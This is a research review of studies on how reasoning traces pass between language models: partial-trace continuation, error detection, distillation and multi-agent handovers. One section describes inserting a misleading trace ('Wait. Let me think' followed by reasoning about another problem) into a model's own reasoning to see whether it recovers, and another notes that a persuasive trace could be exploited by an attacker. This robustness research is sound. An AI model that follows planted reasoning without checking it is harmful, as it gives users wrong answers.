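The 88.1% figure for AIME may include problems the receivers could already solve alone, because the researchers don't say they excluded them. In a further analysis, they did exclude such problems, along with every prefix that contained the answer. This left 494 cases in which the receiver failed without help but succeeded with an unfinished trace.

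A language model classified what the useful prefixes contained, and its labels matched the researchers' judgment in 42 of the 50 cases they checked. In 235 cases, the prefix mainly offered an approach. For example, in a problem about a game where players remove one or four tokens at a time, the prefix explained how to identify losing positions from smaller ones but left the receiver to find the pattern. In another 234 cases, the prefix contained concrete progress, such as an equation derived from the problem's conditions. The remaining 25 were mixed or unclear.

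Some of the 494 successes were probably luck. Suppose a receiver solves a problem on 30% of attempts, with or without a prefix. It will get at least three of five attempts right about 16% of the time, so it will usually fail the initial test. But if it is then tested with six useless prefixes, it has about a 66% chance of passing at least once. Luck can't explain the whole result, though, because average accuracy also rose as the prefixes grew longer.

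Bachmann, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *The Potential of CoT for Reasoning*, also found that partial traces help. Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, became much more accurate on AIME problems when it continued traces from Qwen3-32B or GPT-OSS-20B. As little as 20% of a trace allowed weaker models to solve problems they hadn't solved before. Traces from the larger Qwen model helped more than those from the unrelated GPT model.

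Bachmann and colleagues tested which parts of a trace matter by restarting a model from successive points in it, usually 128 times at each point, and measuring how often it reached the right answer. Sometimes the chance of success jumped at a clever observation, such as noticing a problem's symmetry. In other cases the crucial step looked trivial. On a question about a walk with a coffee stop, a small Qwen model could already set up the equations and solve for the walking speed. It was much more likely to fail at substituting that speed into an equation to find the length of the stop, a step that a provider would have left out if it explained only what a person would find hard.

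A partial trace can also make the receiver worse. In *Reasoning Relay* (2025), Lu, Zhang and colleagues had two smaller models continue solutions to 5,000 maths problems from larger or stronger ones. The cuts came after 25%, 50% and 75% of the solution, measured by the provider's accumulated uncertainty about its tokens instead of by length:

| Receiver and provider | Receiver alone | 25% | 50% | 75% |
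|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, from Llama 3.1 70B | 47.8% | 42.2% | 46.3% | 50.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, from Gemma 3 4B | 47.8% | 43.6% | 53.2% | 63.8% |
| Gemma 3 1B, from Gemma 3 4B | 36.3% | 41.8% | 49.9% | 55.3% |
| Gemma 3 1B, from Llama 3.1 70B | 36.3% | 36.2% | 38.5% | 42.0% |

Llama 3.1 8B did worse with the first quarter of a solution than with none, whichever model wrote it. At every truncation point, it did better with Gemma 3 4B's solutions than with those of the larger Llama model. These results don't support the claim, emphasized by Lu and colleagues, that reasoning transfers better within a model family. Gemma was the more accurate provider (68.1% against 60.8%), which may matter more than family. These models are older and don't write the long traces of a reasoning model.

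### Recovering from someone else's wrong turn

Li and Goyal (2025), in *Off-Trajectory Reasoning*, tested 15 open-weight models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters on misleading and correct reasoning. For the misleading test in mathematics, they used 200 problems that every model had solved in all eight attempts. They cut off the model's own trace and inserted "Wait. Let me think" followed by the start of a trace about a different problem. To recover, the model had to abandon the inserted reasoning and return to the original question.

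The models recovered 74.9% of the time on average, compared with a 100% success rate without the insertion. On a similar programming test, the average was 59.1%. AM-Thinking-32B had the best maths scores but recovered only 33.4% of the time, while Qwen3-1.7B, one of the weaker models at maths, almost always recovered.

| Model | Average on maths benchmarks | Average recovery | Recovery, insertion at the start | The same, with the opening paragraph kept |
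|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 59.9% | 98.4% | 97.0% | 100.0% |
| R1-Qwen-32B | 72.3% | 69.8% | 21.0% | 74.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 81.0% | 71.8% | 32.5% | 75.0% |
| AM-Thinking-32B | 82.6% | 33.4% | 16.5% | 55.0% |

Insertions did the most damage when they came at the start of the reasoning. Keeping the first paragraph of the model's own trace, which often restates the question, made recovery much more likely. The original question was in the context window in both cases, but the models seem to have treated the problem in their latest reasoning as the one to solve.

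Lengthening the insertion reduced recovery less than one would expect if it were overloading the models. In a version with problems chosen separately for each model, Li and Goyal doubled the insertion from 20% to 40% of the other trace. Averaged over the four positions tested at both lengths, recovery fell only from 51% to 47%, and six of the 15 models showed practically no decline.

Training mattered more. Li and Goyal trained small models on correct solutions from three different teachers. The models trained on AM-Thinking-32B's solutions recovered less well than the others, despite similar benchmark scores. Further training that rewarded correct answers closed the gap, so this weakness looks like a learned habit.

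The test is harder than many real cases in which one model receives another's reasoning, because the inserted text sat inside the model's own reasoning and imitated the way such models correct themselves. A model might reject the same text more easily if it were labeled as another model's work.

### Correct guidance on problems out of reach

In the opposite test, Li and Goyal chose maths problems that a model had solved at most once in eight attempts. They gave it the first 20%, 40%, 60% or 80% of a stronger model's trace and let it continue. On the problems that were this hard for all ten models tested, no model averaged more than 9.2%. Training a model on a stronger model's solutions didn't help it use the stronger model's guidance.

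This seems to contradict the near-perfect transfer that Cheng and colleagues report. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, which both studies used as a receiver, shows why the results are compatible. These are its scores in Li and Goyal's test:

| Share of the trace shown | Problems hard for all ten models | Problems hard for this model | Traces for the latter that already contained the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
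| 20% | 5.2% | 20.8% | 5.4% |
| 40% | 5.8% | 29.6% | 15.7% |
| 60% | 10.4% | 40.0% | 27.6% |
| 80% | 13.3% | 49.7% | 34.8% |

The choice of problems makes the largest difference. With 80% of the trace, the model solved about half of the problems it found hard, but only 13.3% of those that all ten models had failed. On problems it could already solve every time, it scored 98.4% with guidance. Cheng and colleagues gave every receiver the same problems, including ones it could solve alone. As a rough check, suppose a model reliably solves 40% of a test and rarely solves the rest. If it scored 98.4% on the first group and 49.7% on the second, its overall score would be about 69%. These results could be reported as successful transfer or, if only the hardest problems were counted, as almost complete failure.

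The studies also gave models different amounts of the trace. The gaps of 0.17 to 3.63 points come from complete traces, in which the provider has normally finished and stated its answer. Li and Goyal never showed more than 80% of a trace, and their 9.2% is an average that includes much shorter prefixes. They also scored each prefix length separately, whereas Cheng and colleagues' first-success figures require success on only one of several prefixes.

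Leakage inflates both sets of results but doesn't fully explain either. In Li and Goyal's individually chosen problems, an average of 18.6% of the guiding traces already contained the answer. They conclude that even the models' low scores were inflated. That is fair, but copying can't explain one model's score of 20.8% when only 5.4% of the traces contained the answer. The model may have solved a few of the other problems unaided, since the selection allowed problems it had solved once in eight attempts, but it probably also continued some of the supplied reasoning.

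Models also sometimes failed when the trace contained the answer. With 80% of a trace, R1-Qwen-1.5B scored 43.0%, although 46.2% of the traces contained the answer. Li and Goyal found that models sometimes rejected a correct answer and pursued a wrong approach. These failures resemble the cases where reasoning models overrode a condition they had correctly restated.

Li and Goyal also compared copying with continuing on programming problems that each model found hard. They made seven models answer immediately after the guidance, much as Cheng and colleagues did. They say that immediate answers matched or beat further reasoning for most models when the prefix was long, and conclude that the models couldn't genuinely continue the work.

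The paper's figures support a weaker conclusion. When given 80% of the trace, only three of the seven models did better by answering immediately than by reasoning further. When given 20%, all seven did better by reasoning further, although for some the difference was tiny. OpenThinker3-1.5B scored 29.4% when it continued and 10.4% when it answered immediately. Further reasoning is most useful when there is work left to do, and it can lead the receiver away from a correct result when the provider has nearly finished.

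Neither study shows that hard traces overload the models that receive them, because neither varied a trace's length or density while keeping its content the same.

### Following without checking

In *Do explanations generalize across large reasoning models?*, Pal, Bau and Singh (2026) removed explicit answers from reasoning traces before giving the traces to other models. They tested five models on 100 medical questions that required calculating a value from a patient's notes. Without any reasoning, two models gave the same answer about 25% of the time. With shared reasoning, agreement rose to as much as 66%, and the models also agreed more often on wrong answers.

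The effect on accuracy depended on which model wrote the trace. OpenThinker-7B scored 24% with its own reasoning and 44% with a trace from GPT-OSS-20B. But GPT-OSS-20B fell from 43% with its own reasoning to 24% with a trace from a 1.5-billion-parameter model. A receiving model that could judge the quality of reasoning should have gained from good traces without losing so much from bad ones.

These results show that receivers use more than a stated answer, but not that they understand the argument. If a trace gives the right formula and fills in the patient's numbers, the receiver only has to do the arithmetic. Pal and colleagues also trained a small DeepSeek model to answer the medical questions. After training, its traces led other models to the same answer 39% of the time, up from 11%, but their accuracy hardly changed (30% before and 29% after).

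In *Evaluating Chain-of-Thought Reasoning through Reusability and Verifiability*, Aggarwal, Mishra and Awekar (2026) tried to measure how usable a reasoning trace is, separately from the provider's accuracy. They gave traces from four provider models to ten small receiver models, on five benchmarks covering maths, science, commonsense and multi-step questions.

They define verifiability as the percentage of questions on which a receiver with the trace gives the same answer as the provider. Reusability is based only on questions that the provider got right. If the receiver was wrong by itself, it gets the provider's trace, and the researchers count it as helped if it becomes right. If the receiver was already right, it gets a deliberately corrupted version, and they count it as harmed if it becomes wrong. The score is:

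100 × (number helped + number harmed) / number the provider got right

These are the results on GSM8K, the school maths problems:

| Provider | Accuracy | Reusability | Verifiability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 93 | 66 | 79 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 78 | 73 | 71 |
| Phi-4-reasoning 14B | 81 | 84 | 88 |
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 94 | 67 | 80 |

The most accurate provider didn't have the most reusable or verifiable traces. Across the five benchmarks, the average rank correlation between accuracy and verifiability was only 0.20. Between accuracy and reusability it was −0.53, so more accurate providers tended to have less reusable traces. These correlations are based on only four providers. The comparison also puts more accurate providers at a disadvantage, because their scores include harder questions that less accurate providers got wrong.

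High reusability isn't always desirable. A receiver might answer 40 of 100 questions correctly on its own. If it then follows every trace, the correct traces will fix its 60 errors and the corrupted ones will make its 40 right answers wrong, for a perfect reusability score of 100. If it followed only the correct traces, it would score 60. Aggarwal and colleagues acknowledge that the metric measures persuasiveness and that an attacker could exploit a high-scoring trace.

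High verifiability could also come from receivers copying answers from the traces, since the paper doesn't mention removing them. The smallest receivers couldn't always copy the answers, though. On commonsense questions with five options, the five weakest receivers matched Gemma's answer 22% of the time, barely more than the 20% expected from guessing. The five stronger receivers matched it 61% of the time.

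A later version of the study reports help and harm separately, using seven receivers and four of the benchmarks. Depending on the benchmark, correct traces fixed 64% to 74% of the receivers' errors, and corrupted traces overturned 28% to 49% of the receivers' correct answers. DeepSeek-R1's traces did the least harm, but partly because it often declined to corrupt them. If it also declined in the original experiment, its reusability would have been lower for a reason unrelated to how clear its reasoning was. Larger receivers were not reliably harder to mislead, as Llama 3.1 70B was easier to mislead than the much smaller Phi-4 on every benchmark.

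Cheng and colleagues propose saving computation by stopping the provider early, once several receivers agree on an answer. The receivers' readiness to follow limits this method. It can't guard against a bad trace, because receivers that share the same wrong reasoning may well agree on the same wrong answer. On AIME, stopping when two receivers first agreed lowered accuracy by 27 points if they had to answer at once and by 10 if they could reason further. Waiting until four receivers agreed on the same answer at two successive prefixes kept accuracy within about 1.5 points of the provider's, while using 74% to 82% of its trace. The saving doesn't account for the computation used to run the receivers.

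## Are long or dense reasoning traces harder for a weaker model to use?

Long reasoning traces don't seem to overload weaker models that receive them. In the largest comparison so far, small models did better with the long, repetitive traces of Kimi K2 Thinking and DeepSeek-R1 than with the concise ones of GPT-OSS-120B, even though GPT-OSS-120B was the most accurate provider. Very dense traces may be harder to use, but there is less evidence for that. Long traces do cause problems when small models train on them, and even strong models miss many of the errors in long traces.

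### Two measures of a useful trace

For *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) collected 84,396 traces from 12 open-weight reasoning models. The traces covered 5,000 competition maths problems (MATH), 448 graduate-level science questions (GPQA) and 1,585 logic questions from the American law school admission test (LSAT). The receivers, Phi-3-Mini (3.8 billion parameters) and Llama-3.2-1B (one billion), got prefixes of each trace that grew by three sentences at a time, and could write up to 1,024 further tokens before answering. Only traces that ended in the right answer counted.

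The first measure, first-order transfer utility, is the receiver's average accuracy over the whole course of a trace. The researchers divided each trace into 50 equal parts, took the accuracy at each one and averaged the 50 results. A toy version with five parts, again adding the numbers from 1 to 100, shows how this works:

| Sentence added to the prefix | Receiver's answer |
|---|---|
| Pair 1 with 100, 2 with 99, and so on. | Wrong |
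| Each pair makes 101. | Wrong |
| There are 50 pairs. | Right |
| 50 × 101 = 5,050. | Right |
| So the answer is 5,050. | Right |

The receiver is right at three of the five points, so the score is 60%. A trace that opened with "the answer is 5,050" would score 100% if the receiver copied that answer, even though the trace would contain no reasoning.

The second measure is meant to catch that. Second-order transfer utility looks at where the receiver first succeeds, across many traces from the same provider. If h(x) is the share of first successes that come at point x, the score is the entropy of those shares, divided by its largest possible value:

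−Σ h(x) log h(x) / log(number of points)

With five points, a provider scores 0% if the receiver always first succeeds at the third sentence. It scores 43% (log 2 / log 5) if half the first successes come at the third sentence and half at the fourth, and 100% if the first successes are spread evenly over all five.

A high second-order score could mean that a provider releases information steadily, as Roytburg and colleagues interpret it, but a provider whose traces each depend on one crucial sentence, in a different place every time, would also score 100%. The score also has a correlation of −0.91 with trace length, and the way the prefixes grow may explain much of that. Three sentences are 20% of a 15-sentence trace but only 1% of a 300-sentence one. If a receiver needs almost no help with a problem, its first success will always fall at the very start of a long trace, but at various points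 in short ones. The first-order score is more informative than the second-order score.

### Long traces came out ahead

These are averages over the three tests. A sentence counts as a near-repeat if it means almost the same as an earlier sentence in the trace.

| Provider | Accuracy | Tokens per trace | Near-repeats | First-order transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 70% | 4,312 | 31% | 61.2% |
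| OpenReasoning-32B | 58% | 5,716 | 18% | 60.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 70% | 4,767 | 22% | 56.9% |
| QwQ-32B | 51% | 3,783 | 16% | 52.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 57% | 3,372 | 24% | 48.0% |
| Qwen3-4B | 64% | 3,747 | 33% | 47.8% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 49% | 686 | 10% | 45.1% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 53% | 696 | 11% | 44.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 76% | 2,141 | 8% | 43.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill | 68% | 3,099 | 23% | 43.3% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 81% | 1,462 | 7% | 43.0% |
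| Magistral Small | 62% | 960 | 14% | 41.8% |

Kimi K2 Thinking ranked first and DeepSeek-R1 third, while GPT-OSS-120B ranked eleventh with traces about a third as long. The correlation between a provider's trace length and its first-order score was 0.83 on both MATH and GPQA, and 0.69 on LSAT. If long traces overloaded small receivers, these correlations should have been negative.

If overload were the cause, concise providers would also rank higher with the smallest receivers than with large ones. Roytburg and colleagues repeated the test on a subset of MATH with a 70-billion-parameter Llama model as the receiver, and the providers ranked in nearly the same order as with Phi-3-Mini (a correlation of 0.92).

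However, some of the advantage of long traces comes from how the score is calculated. Suppose the provider in the toy example adds five sentences that check the result. The receiver is now right at eight points out of ten, so the score rises from 60% to 80%, although it learned nothing from the extra sentences. To measure this effect, the researchers left out every prefix that already stated the answer. Kimi fell from first to sixth on MATH and from second to ninth on GPQA, so much of its lead came from answer leakage. But DeepSeek-R1 stayed in the top three on every test, and OpenReasoning-32B came first on all of them.

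A given percentage of a long trace also contains more text than the same percentage of a short one. Half of an average DeepSeek-R1 trace on MATH is about three times as long as a whole trace from GPT-OSS-120B. When the researchers corrected the scores for length, the new rankings correlated only loosely with the old ones on MATH (0.41) and GPQA (0.44), and more closely on LSAT (0.80). They take the pooled correlation of 0.73 as evidence that the score measures more than length. That seems right for LSAT, but on MATH and GPQA, length, or something that comes with it such as fuller working, accounts for much of the ranking.

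### Do the best models write the least usable traces?

According to the paper's abstract, the most accurate and the most efficient models rank lowest for transfer. The table supports this for GPT-OSS-120B but few other models. Kimi K2 Thinking and DeepSeek-R1 tied for third in accuracy and ranked first and third for transfer. Gemma 3 12B wrote the shortest traces and ranked seventh for transfer. Magistral Small ranked last for transfer and was concise, but it was only seventh in accuracy. The average transfer rank is 6.7 for the six most accurate providers and 6.3 for the six least accurate. Ranks also exaggerate the differences in the lower half, where only 3.3 points separate seventh place from twelfth.

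Roytburg and colleagues report a correlation of −0.39 between accuracy and first-order transfer across 36 combinations of provider and test, which mixes differences between providers with differences between tests. On MATH, the providers were very accurate (83% on average) and transfer was low (45%), while on GPQA they were less accurate (50%) and transfer was higher (55%), perhaps because a receiver can guess on a test with four options. That difference between the tests would produce a negative correlation even if accurate providers wrote perfectly usable traces. Within each test, the scores listed in the paper give correlations of about −0.25 for MATH, −0.14 for GPQA and −0.06 for LSAT. With 12 providers, none of these is distinguishable from zero.

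The researchers cut off every provider at 8,192 tokens, which may also have favored the less accurate providers. OpenReasoning-32B averaged 6,816 tokens on GPQA and got only 29% of the questions right, so it probably reached the limit on many of them. The limit would have made wordy providers look less accurate than they are.

Aggarwal and colleagues' comparison also had the other problem, since providers that solve more problems may be scored on harder ones. The researchers say in one place that they used only problems all 12 providers had solved, which would avoid this. Elsewhere they describe using every problem a provider solved, and their count of 49,991 correct traces on MATH alone fits this second description.

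So the finding that long traces transfer well is fairly solid, and the finding that accurate models write unhelpful ones is not.

### Very compact traces

Luo, Ren and colleagues (*Capable yet Parsimonious*, September 2026) found that weaker models recovered less from a frontier model's very compact reasoning traces than stronger models did, and sometimes missed an answer stated in the trace. The traces they compared also differed in correctness, content and style, so the study did not isolate compactness as the cause.

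Density could plausibly make a trace harder for a weaker model to use, because a compact trace leaves out routine steps, and small models can fail at those, as in Bachmann and colleagues' coffee-stop problem. If the weaker model can't supply a missing step, it faces a gap in the reasoning rather than too much to process, so "overload" is a poor name for the problem.

None of these studies rewrote the same trace at different lengths, so they can't separate the effects of length and density from the effects of other differences between the models that wrote the traces.

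### Learning from long traces

Developers often train a small model (the student) on traces from a larger one (the teacher), which is called distillation. One might expect cognitive load theory to work better here, since it was originally about learning, and distillation changes the student's parameters.

Li, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners*, trained ten students on solutions to the same 7,500 maths problems. One version of each student learned from long traces by QwQ-32B-Preview, a reasoning model, and another from short solutions by Qwen2.5-32B, an ordinary model of the same size. These are the average scores of the Qwen2.5 students on five maths tests:

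| Student's parameters | After long traces | After short solutions |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 14.8 | 19.5 |
| 1.5 billion | 27.0 | 34.2 |
| 3 billion | 40.3 | 43.4 |
| 7 billion | 48.9 | 47.2 |
| 14 billion | 59.2 | 54.3 |
| 32 billion | 73.0 | 59.3 |

The Llama students showed the same pattern, with long traces becoming the better choice somewhere between 3 and 8 billion parameters. Teacher size mattered less. The smallest Qwen student scored 20.4 after learning from a teacher with 3 billion parameters and 16.9 after one with 72 billion, but the student with 3 billion parameters did about equally well with either teacher.

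Li and colleagues conclude that small models have trouble learning from long, complex reasoning. Yet the student with 3 billion parameters got its best score, 45.9, when trained on one long trace for every four short solutions. If it could not learn from long traces at all, replacing some of the short solutions with them should have lowered its score.

The amount of training mattered a great deal. In *Through the Valley*, Luo, Li and colleagues (2025) trained nine students on between 8,000 and 220,000 traces from DeepSeek-R1 and compared each student's scores before and after training. After 8,000 traces, even the 14-billion-parameter student had dropped from 50% to 45%. It was well above its starting point after 16,000, and a 1.5-billion-parameter student was slightly above its own after 32,000. Two of the smallest students never recovered. After all 220,000 traces, Qwen2.5-0.5B scored 11%,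 down from 14%, and Gemma 3 1B scored 15%, down from 24%.

The earlier study used 7,500 examples, close to the amount that gave the worst results in this one. The earlier study may also have overstated the gap by making its students always choose the most likely next token. Luo and colleagues avoided that setting because it makes models with long outputs repeat themselves.

The Qwen students picked up the style of a reasoning model before they learned to reason like one. After training on 8,000 traces, the share of their answers that contained some reflection, such as a "wait" followed by a second look, rose from under 5% to about 75%. On simple arithmetic, Qwen2.5-7B's answers grew from about 600 tokens to 3,600 and its accuracy fell by 30%, as it restated equations and made new mistakes along the way.

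More training corrected this habit in most of the students. The two that never recovered are better candidates for a real limit of size, but that would be a limit on what a model can learn, which isn't strong evidence about how well it can use a trace in its context window. *Where Do Distilled Students Store Thinking?* (November 2026) still lists it as established that small students learn better from short solutions, get worse when trained on a small amount of long data, and don't always gain from the strongest teacher.

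### Finding the error in a long trace

*Can Large Language Models Detect Errors in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning?* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduced DeltaBench, which tests whether models can find the errors in long reasoning traces. It contains 1,236 traces, averaging 4,418 tokens, in which human annotators marked the sections that contained errors. Models are scored by F1, which combines the share of these sections that a model finds with the share of the sections it flags that actually contain errors. GPT-4-turbo scored highest, at 40.8%. It found 57% of the errors, but only 37% of the sections it flagged were wrong. Reasoning models had no advantage, and DeepSeek-R1 did 36% worse on its own traces than on those of other models.

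Scores were noticeably lower on traces of 4,000 to 7,000 tokens than on traces of 1,000 to 3,000 tokens. Overload could explain the drop, but longer traces probably also come from harder problems, and they contain more correct sections that a model could flag by mistake. Models trained to score one section at a time performed more consistently across lengths but worse overall.

How much models have improved since then depends on the test. *Reasoning Jury* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on Hard2Verify, a set of 200 solutions to advanced competition problems. It used a different score, which combines the share of wrong steps a model catches with the share of correct steps it accepts. GPT-5.4 scored 83.9, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 73.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 69.5. Opus was usually right when it flagged a step, but it missed more than a third of the errors.

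On DeltaBench, however, Opus 4.6 scored 43.4 by the test's own method, barely better than GPT-4-turbo, a much older model. The labels may account for part of the difficulty, because a long trace often contains a wrong turn that the model later corrects, and people can reasonably disagree about whether that is an error. *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made* (2026) still describes this kind of error detection as difficult even for strong verifiers.

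Models also miss errors that they are able to find. Wang and colleagues had three copies of gpt-oss-120b read each Hard2Verify solution separately and then discuss it. Together the copies scored 82.3, 13 points more than the best copy alone, mainly because they caught more of the errors. Since the copies were identical and read the same text, a missed error was often due to chance rather than to the text being too much for the model.

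Deciding whether a whole trace is wrong seems easier than finding the error. A panel of four large open-weight models read 1,920 traces on AIME problems, averaging 13,025 tokens each. It flagged at least one fault in 372 of the 384 traces with a wrong final answer, but also in 505 of the 1,536 with a right one. Some of those 505 may contain real mistakes that did not affect the answer. Models this strong can probably solve many of the problems themselves, which makes a wrong answer much easier to notice.

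Weak models can't rely on that. Roytburg and colleagues asked three of them whether traces were fully correct. Some of the wrong traces were natural failures, on problems that most providers got wrong. The others had been correct until Gemini 2.5 Pro inserted one subtle error that changed the answer. Each figure below averages the share of wrong traces a model rejected and the share of correct traces it accepted, so guessing would give 50%.

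| Checker | Kind of error | MATH | LSAT | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-Mini | Inserted | 86.5% | 64.6% | 56.9% |
| Phi-3-Mini | Natural | 79.3% | 83.0% | 54.2% |
| OLMo-3-7B | Inserted | 85.2% | 65.1% | 54.4% |
| OLMo-3-7B | Natural | 70.4% | 81.4% | 51.2% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Inserted | 40.0% | 55.9% | 52.2% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Natural | 50.1% | 58.0% | 52.0% |

Two of the checkers did well on maths, including Phi-3-Mini, which could solve only 21% of the problems alone. Phi-3-Mini didn't miss more errors in longer traces. On MATH, it caught 83% of the errors inserted into DeepSeek-R1's traces and 77% of those inserted into GPT-OSS-120B's, which were about a sixth as long. For natural errors, the rates were 81% and 35%. Some of DeepSeek-R1's failures may have been easy to spot because the token limit had cut them off before they reached an answer.

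On MATH, reasoning from providers with higher first-order transfer was also easier for Phi-3-Mini to check. First-order transfer had a correlation of 0.85 with Phi-3-Mini's F1 score for inserted errors and 0.81 with its score for natural errors. For inserted errors, most of the relationship remained after correcting for length. On LSAT, the relationship was weaker and was no longer statistically significant after the same correction.

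On GPQA, none of the three checkers did much better than guessing. Roytburg and colleagues suggest that a small model can redo a step of algebra or logic from the trace alone, but can't work out a scientific fact it never learned. Usable traces were no safer on GPQA. Phi-3-Mini accepted all of Kimi K2 Thinking's natural failures and 97.5% of DeepSeek-R1's, but rejected about a quarter of GPT-OSS-120B's.

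## What is lost when one model hands work to another?

Models lose a lot of information when they hand work to one another, some of it before the receiving model starts reading. If one model leaves a condition out of its notes, the next model can't apply that condition, however capable it is. Overload in the receiving model can explain only the loss of information it was given.

A handover is the text one model passes to another with a piece of work. It can be a full reasoning trace, a bare answer, a summary, a structured plan or the original material. Each form can lose a single exception in a different way.

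### One exception in five handovers

Suppose two models share the delivery job from the parcel example. At 10 a.m., a planner reads the forty-page staff handbook and works out where the day's parcels should go. A dispatcher then directs each parcel as it arrives. As before, refrigerated parcels that arrive after 5 p.m. go to the night porter, and all others go to the front desk. A refrigerated parcel for flat 12 is due at 4 p.m. but arrives at 6 p.m.

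| Handover | What the dispatcher gets | How the exception can vanish |
|---|---|---|
| Bare answer | "Flat 12's parcel: front desk" | The answer was right for 4 p.m., and nothing shows that it depended on the time |
| Full trace | All the planner's reasoning | The dispatcher picks up an early misreading that the planner later corrected |
| Summary | "Parcels go to the desk, refrigerated ones to the porter" | The planner dropped the time limit |
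| Structured plan | "Read the label, check for refrigeration, choose desk or porter" | No step tells the dispatcher to check the time |
| Original material | The handbook | The dispatcher misses the rule, or finds last year's version |

The bare answer, the summary and the plan all omit the time limit, but each looks reasonable, so the dispatcher has no reason to suspect that anything is missing. The trace and the handbook still contain the exception, but the dispatcher has to find it and apply it correctly.

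A handover can be short without losing anything. One sentence stating the whole rule would probably work better than the handbook. But the planner has to choose what to keep before it is clear what will matter. For example, at 10 a.m., with the parcel due at 4, the time limit looks irrelevant.

A tester can find where the exception was lost by checking the handover. If the exception isn't there, the planner left it out. The tester has reason to ask whether the dispatcher had too much to read only if the exception is there and the parcel still goes to the wrong place.

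### A few insights instead of a trace

In *Tandem*, Fu, Wu and colleagues (2026) had a large model write short, structured notes for a small model instead of a full reasoning trace. The notes contain four kinds of insight: Goal (what the problem asks for), Planning (the strategy), Retrieval (relevant facts and formulas) and Action (concrete steps and calculations). The template asks for constraints under Goal and edge cases under Planning, so it has a place for an exception like the night porter rule.

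The large model writes the notes in up to three stages, which bring the total to about 100, 500 and then 1,000 tokens. After each stage, the small model processes the problem and the notes so far. A small neural network then estimates how likely the small model is to answer correctly, based on how unlikely it rated each token (perplexity) and how widely it spread its predictions for the next one (entropy). If the estimate passes a threshold, the large model stops writing. If no estimate passes, the small model answers with whichever amount of notes got the highest estimate, possibly none.

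The main test used two DeepSeek reasoning models, with 32 billion and 7 billion parameters, on the 5,000 competition problems in MATH. Compute is given in trillions of arithmetic operations per problem.

| Setup | Accuracy | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Small model alone | 77.14% | 38.25 |
| Large model alone | 80.90% | 168.35 |
| Small model with 1,000 tokens of notes every time | 83.18% | 104.62 |
| Tandem | 83.46% | 99.72 |
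| Small model alone, reasoning mode off | 80.40% | 9.47 |
| Tandem, reasoning mode off | 82.56% | 28.68 |

Tandem beat the large model by 2.56 points while using 59% as much computation. Nearly all of that gain came from the notes. The stopping rule added only 0.28 points and saved about 5% of the computation compared with always writing 1,000 tokens.

The comparison with the large model also makes Tandem look better than it should. With its reasoning mode off, the small model scored within half a point of the large one using less than 6% of the computation. Tandem scored three points higher than the small model did in that mode, but used about ten times the computation. On HumanEval, the programming test, Tandem scored 85.37%, well above the small model's 65.24% but below the large model's 89.02%.

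Fu, Wu and colleagues justify the short notes partly by suggesting that a full trace "may exceed" the small model's comprehension. They never gave the small model a full trace, so their experiment doesn't test this suggestion. Earlier experiments give some reason to doubt it, since weaker models with complete traces usually answered about as well as the provider.

On counting and probability questions, 1,000 tokens of notes from the large model raised the score of a 1.5-billion-parameter model by 7.2 points, from 59.92% to 67.09%. The same kind of notes raised the 7-billion-parameter model's score by 6.5 points. The paper treats the smaller model's final score as a sign of a comprehension problem, since the large model scored 82.07% alone. But if the smaller model had more trouble understanding the notes, its gain should have been smaller than the 7-billion-parameter model's.

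Tandem's errors give a better hint of overload. Of the 5,000 problems, the small model got 310 wrong that it would have got right with fewer notes or none, and 460 wrong that it would have got right with more. Some of the 310 are probably due to chance, because any change to a prompt can change the answer.

A proper test would give the small model the same problems with a full trace, the first 1,000 tokens of that trace, or 1,000 tokens of structured notes, with any stated answers removed. If the small model did worse with the full trace than with its opening, the trace's length could plausibly be the cause. If it did better with the notes than with an equally long piece of trace, that would suggest the improvement came partly from the structure. Tandem makes sense even without this result, because a large model that has written a full trace has already used most of the compute the method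 is meant to save.

Tandem also provides little evidence about lost exceptions, because the small model always receives the original problem along with the notes. If the large model leaves out a condition, the small one can still read it in the problem. This is a sensible safeguard, and it adds little text when the problem is a short maths question.

### Handing the same text on many times

If later models don't see the original, errors can build up from one handover to the next. In *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025) had small models translate short English texts into another language and back, up to 100 times. In one news story, a lorry driver was fined after his load of slabs fell off and wrote off a passing £50,000 car. After ten rounds of translation into Thai and back, a bus had been fined $50,000, and after 50 rounds the bus was receiving $50,000 in compensation.

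The researchers measured the loss of facts by having Claude 3.5 Sonnet check each version's individual facts against the original text. In the most complicated chain, which passed through four other languages in every round, the factual score fell to about 5% after ten rounds and 4% after 100. Llama-3.1-8B lost facts much more slowly when it translated only through French. Chains that only rephrased the English text also lost facts.

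These numbers don't give a rate for ordinary handovers, because those rarely involve translation and the models tested had only 7 to 9 billion parameters. But the losses could be reduced. When the researchers removed nearly all the randomness from Llama's choice of words, its French chain lost a little accuracy in the first two rounds and then stabilized. A more restrictive prompt also preserved more. So repetition alone doesn't destroy a text if each model makes only necessary changes.

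But real work usually requires changes. Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, tested 19 models on editing jobs in 52 fields, from accounting to music notation. They paired every edit with its reverse. For example, a model splits a ledger into files by type of expense, and then a new session merges the files in date order. If both edits are perfect, the result matches the original. Each session starts without memory of the previous ones, so only the documents pass from one session to the next.

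The researchers chained ten of these pairs together, for 20 edits in all, and used a separate program for each field to score how much of the original content survived. The models also received 8,000 to 12,000 tokens of related documents that the edits didn't require. The last row shows what happened without them:

| Model | After 2 edits | After 10 | After 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8% | 86.6% | 80.9% |
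| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2% | 79.5% | 73.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.3% | 79.4% | 71.5% |
| GPT-5.4, without the unneeded documents | 94.7% | 83.5% | 77.8% |

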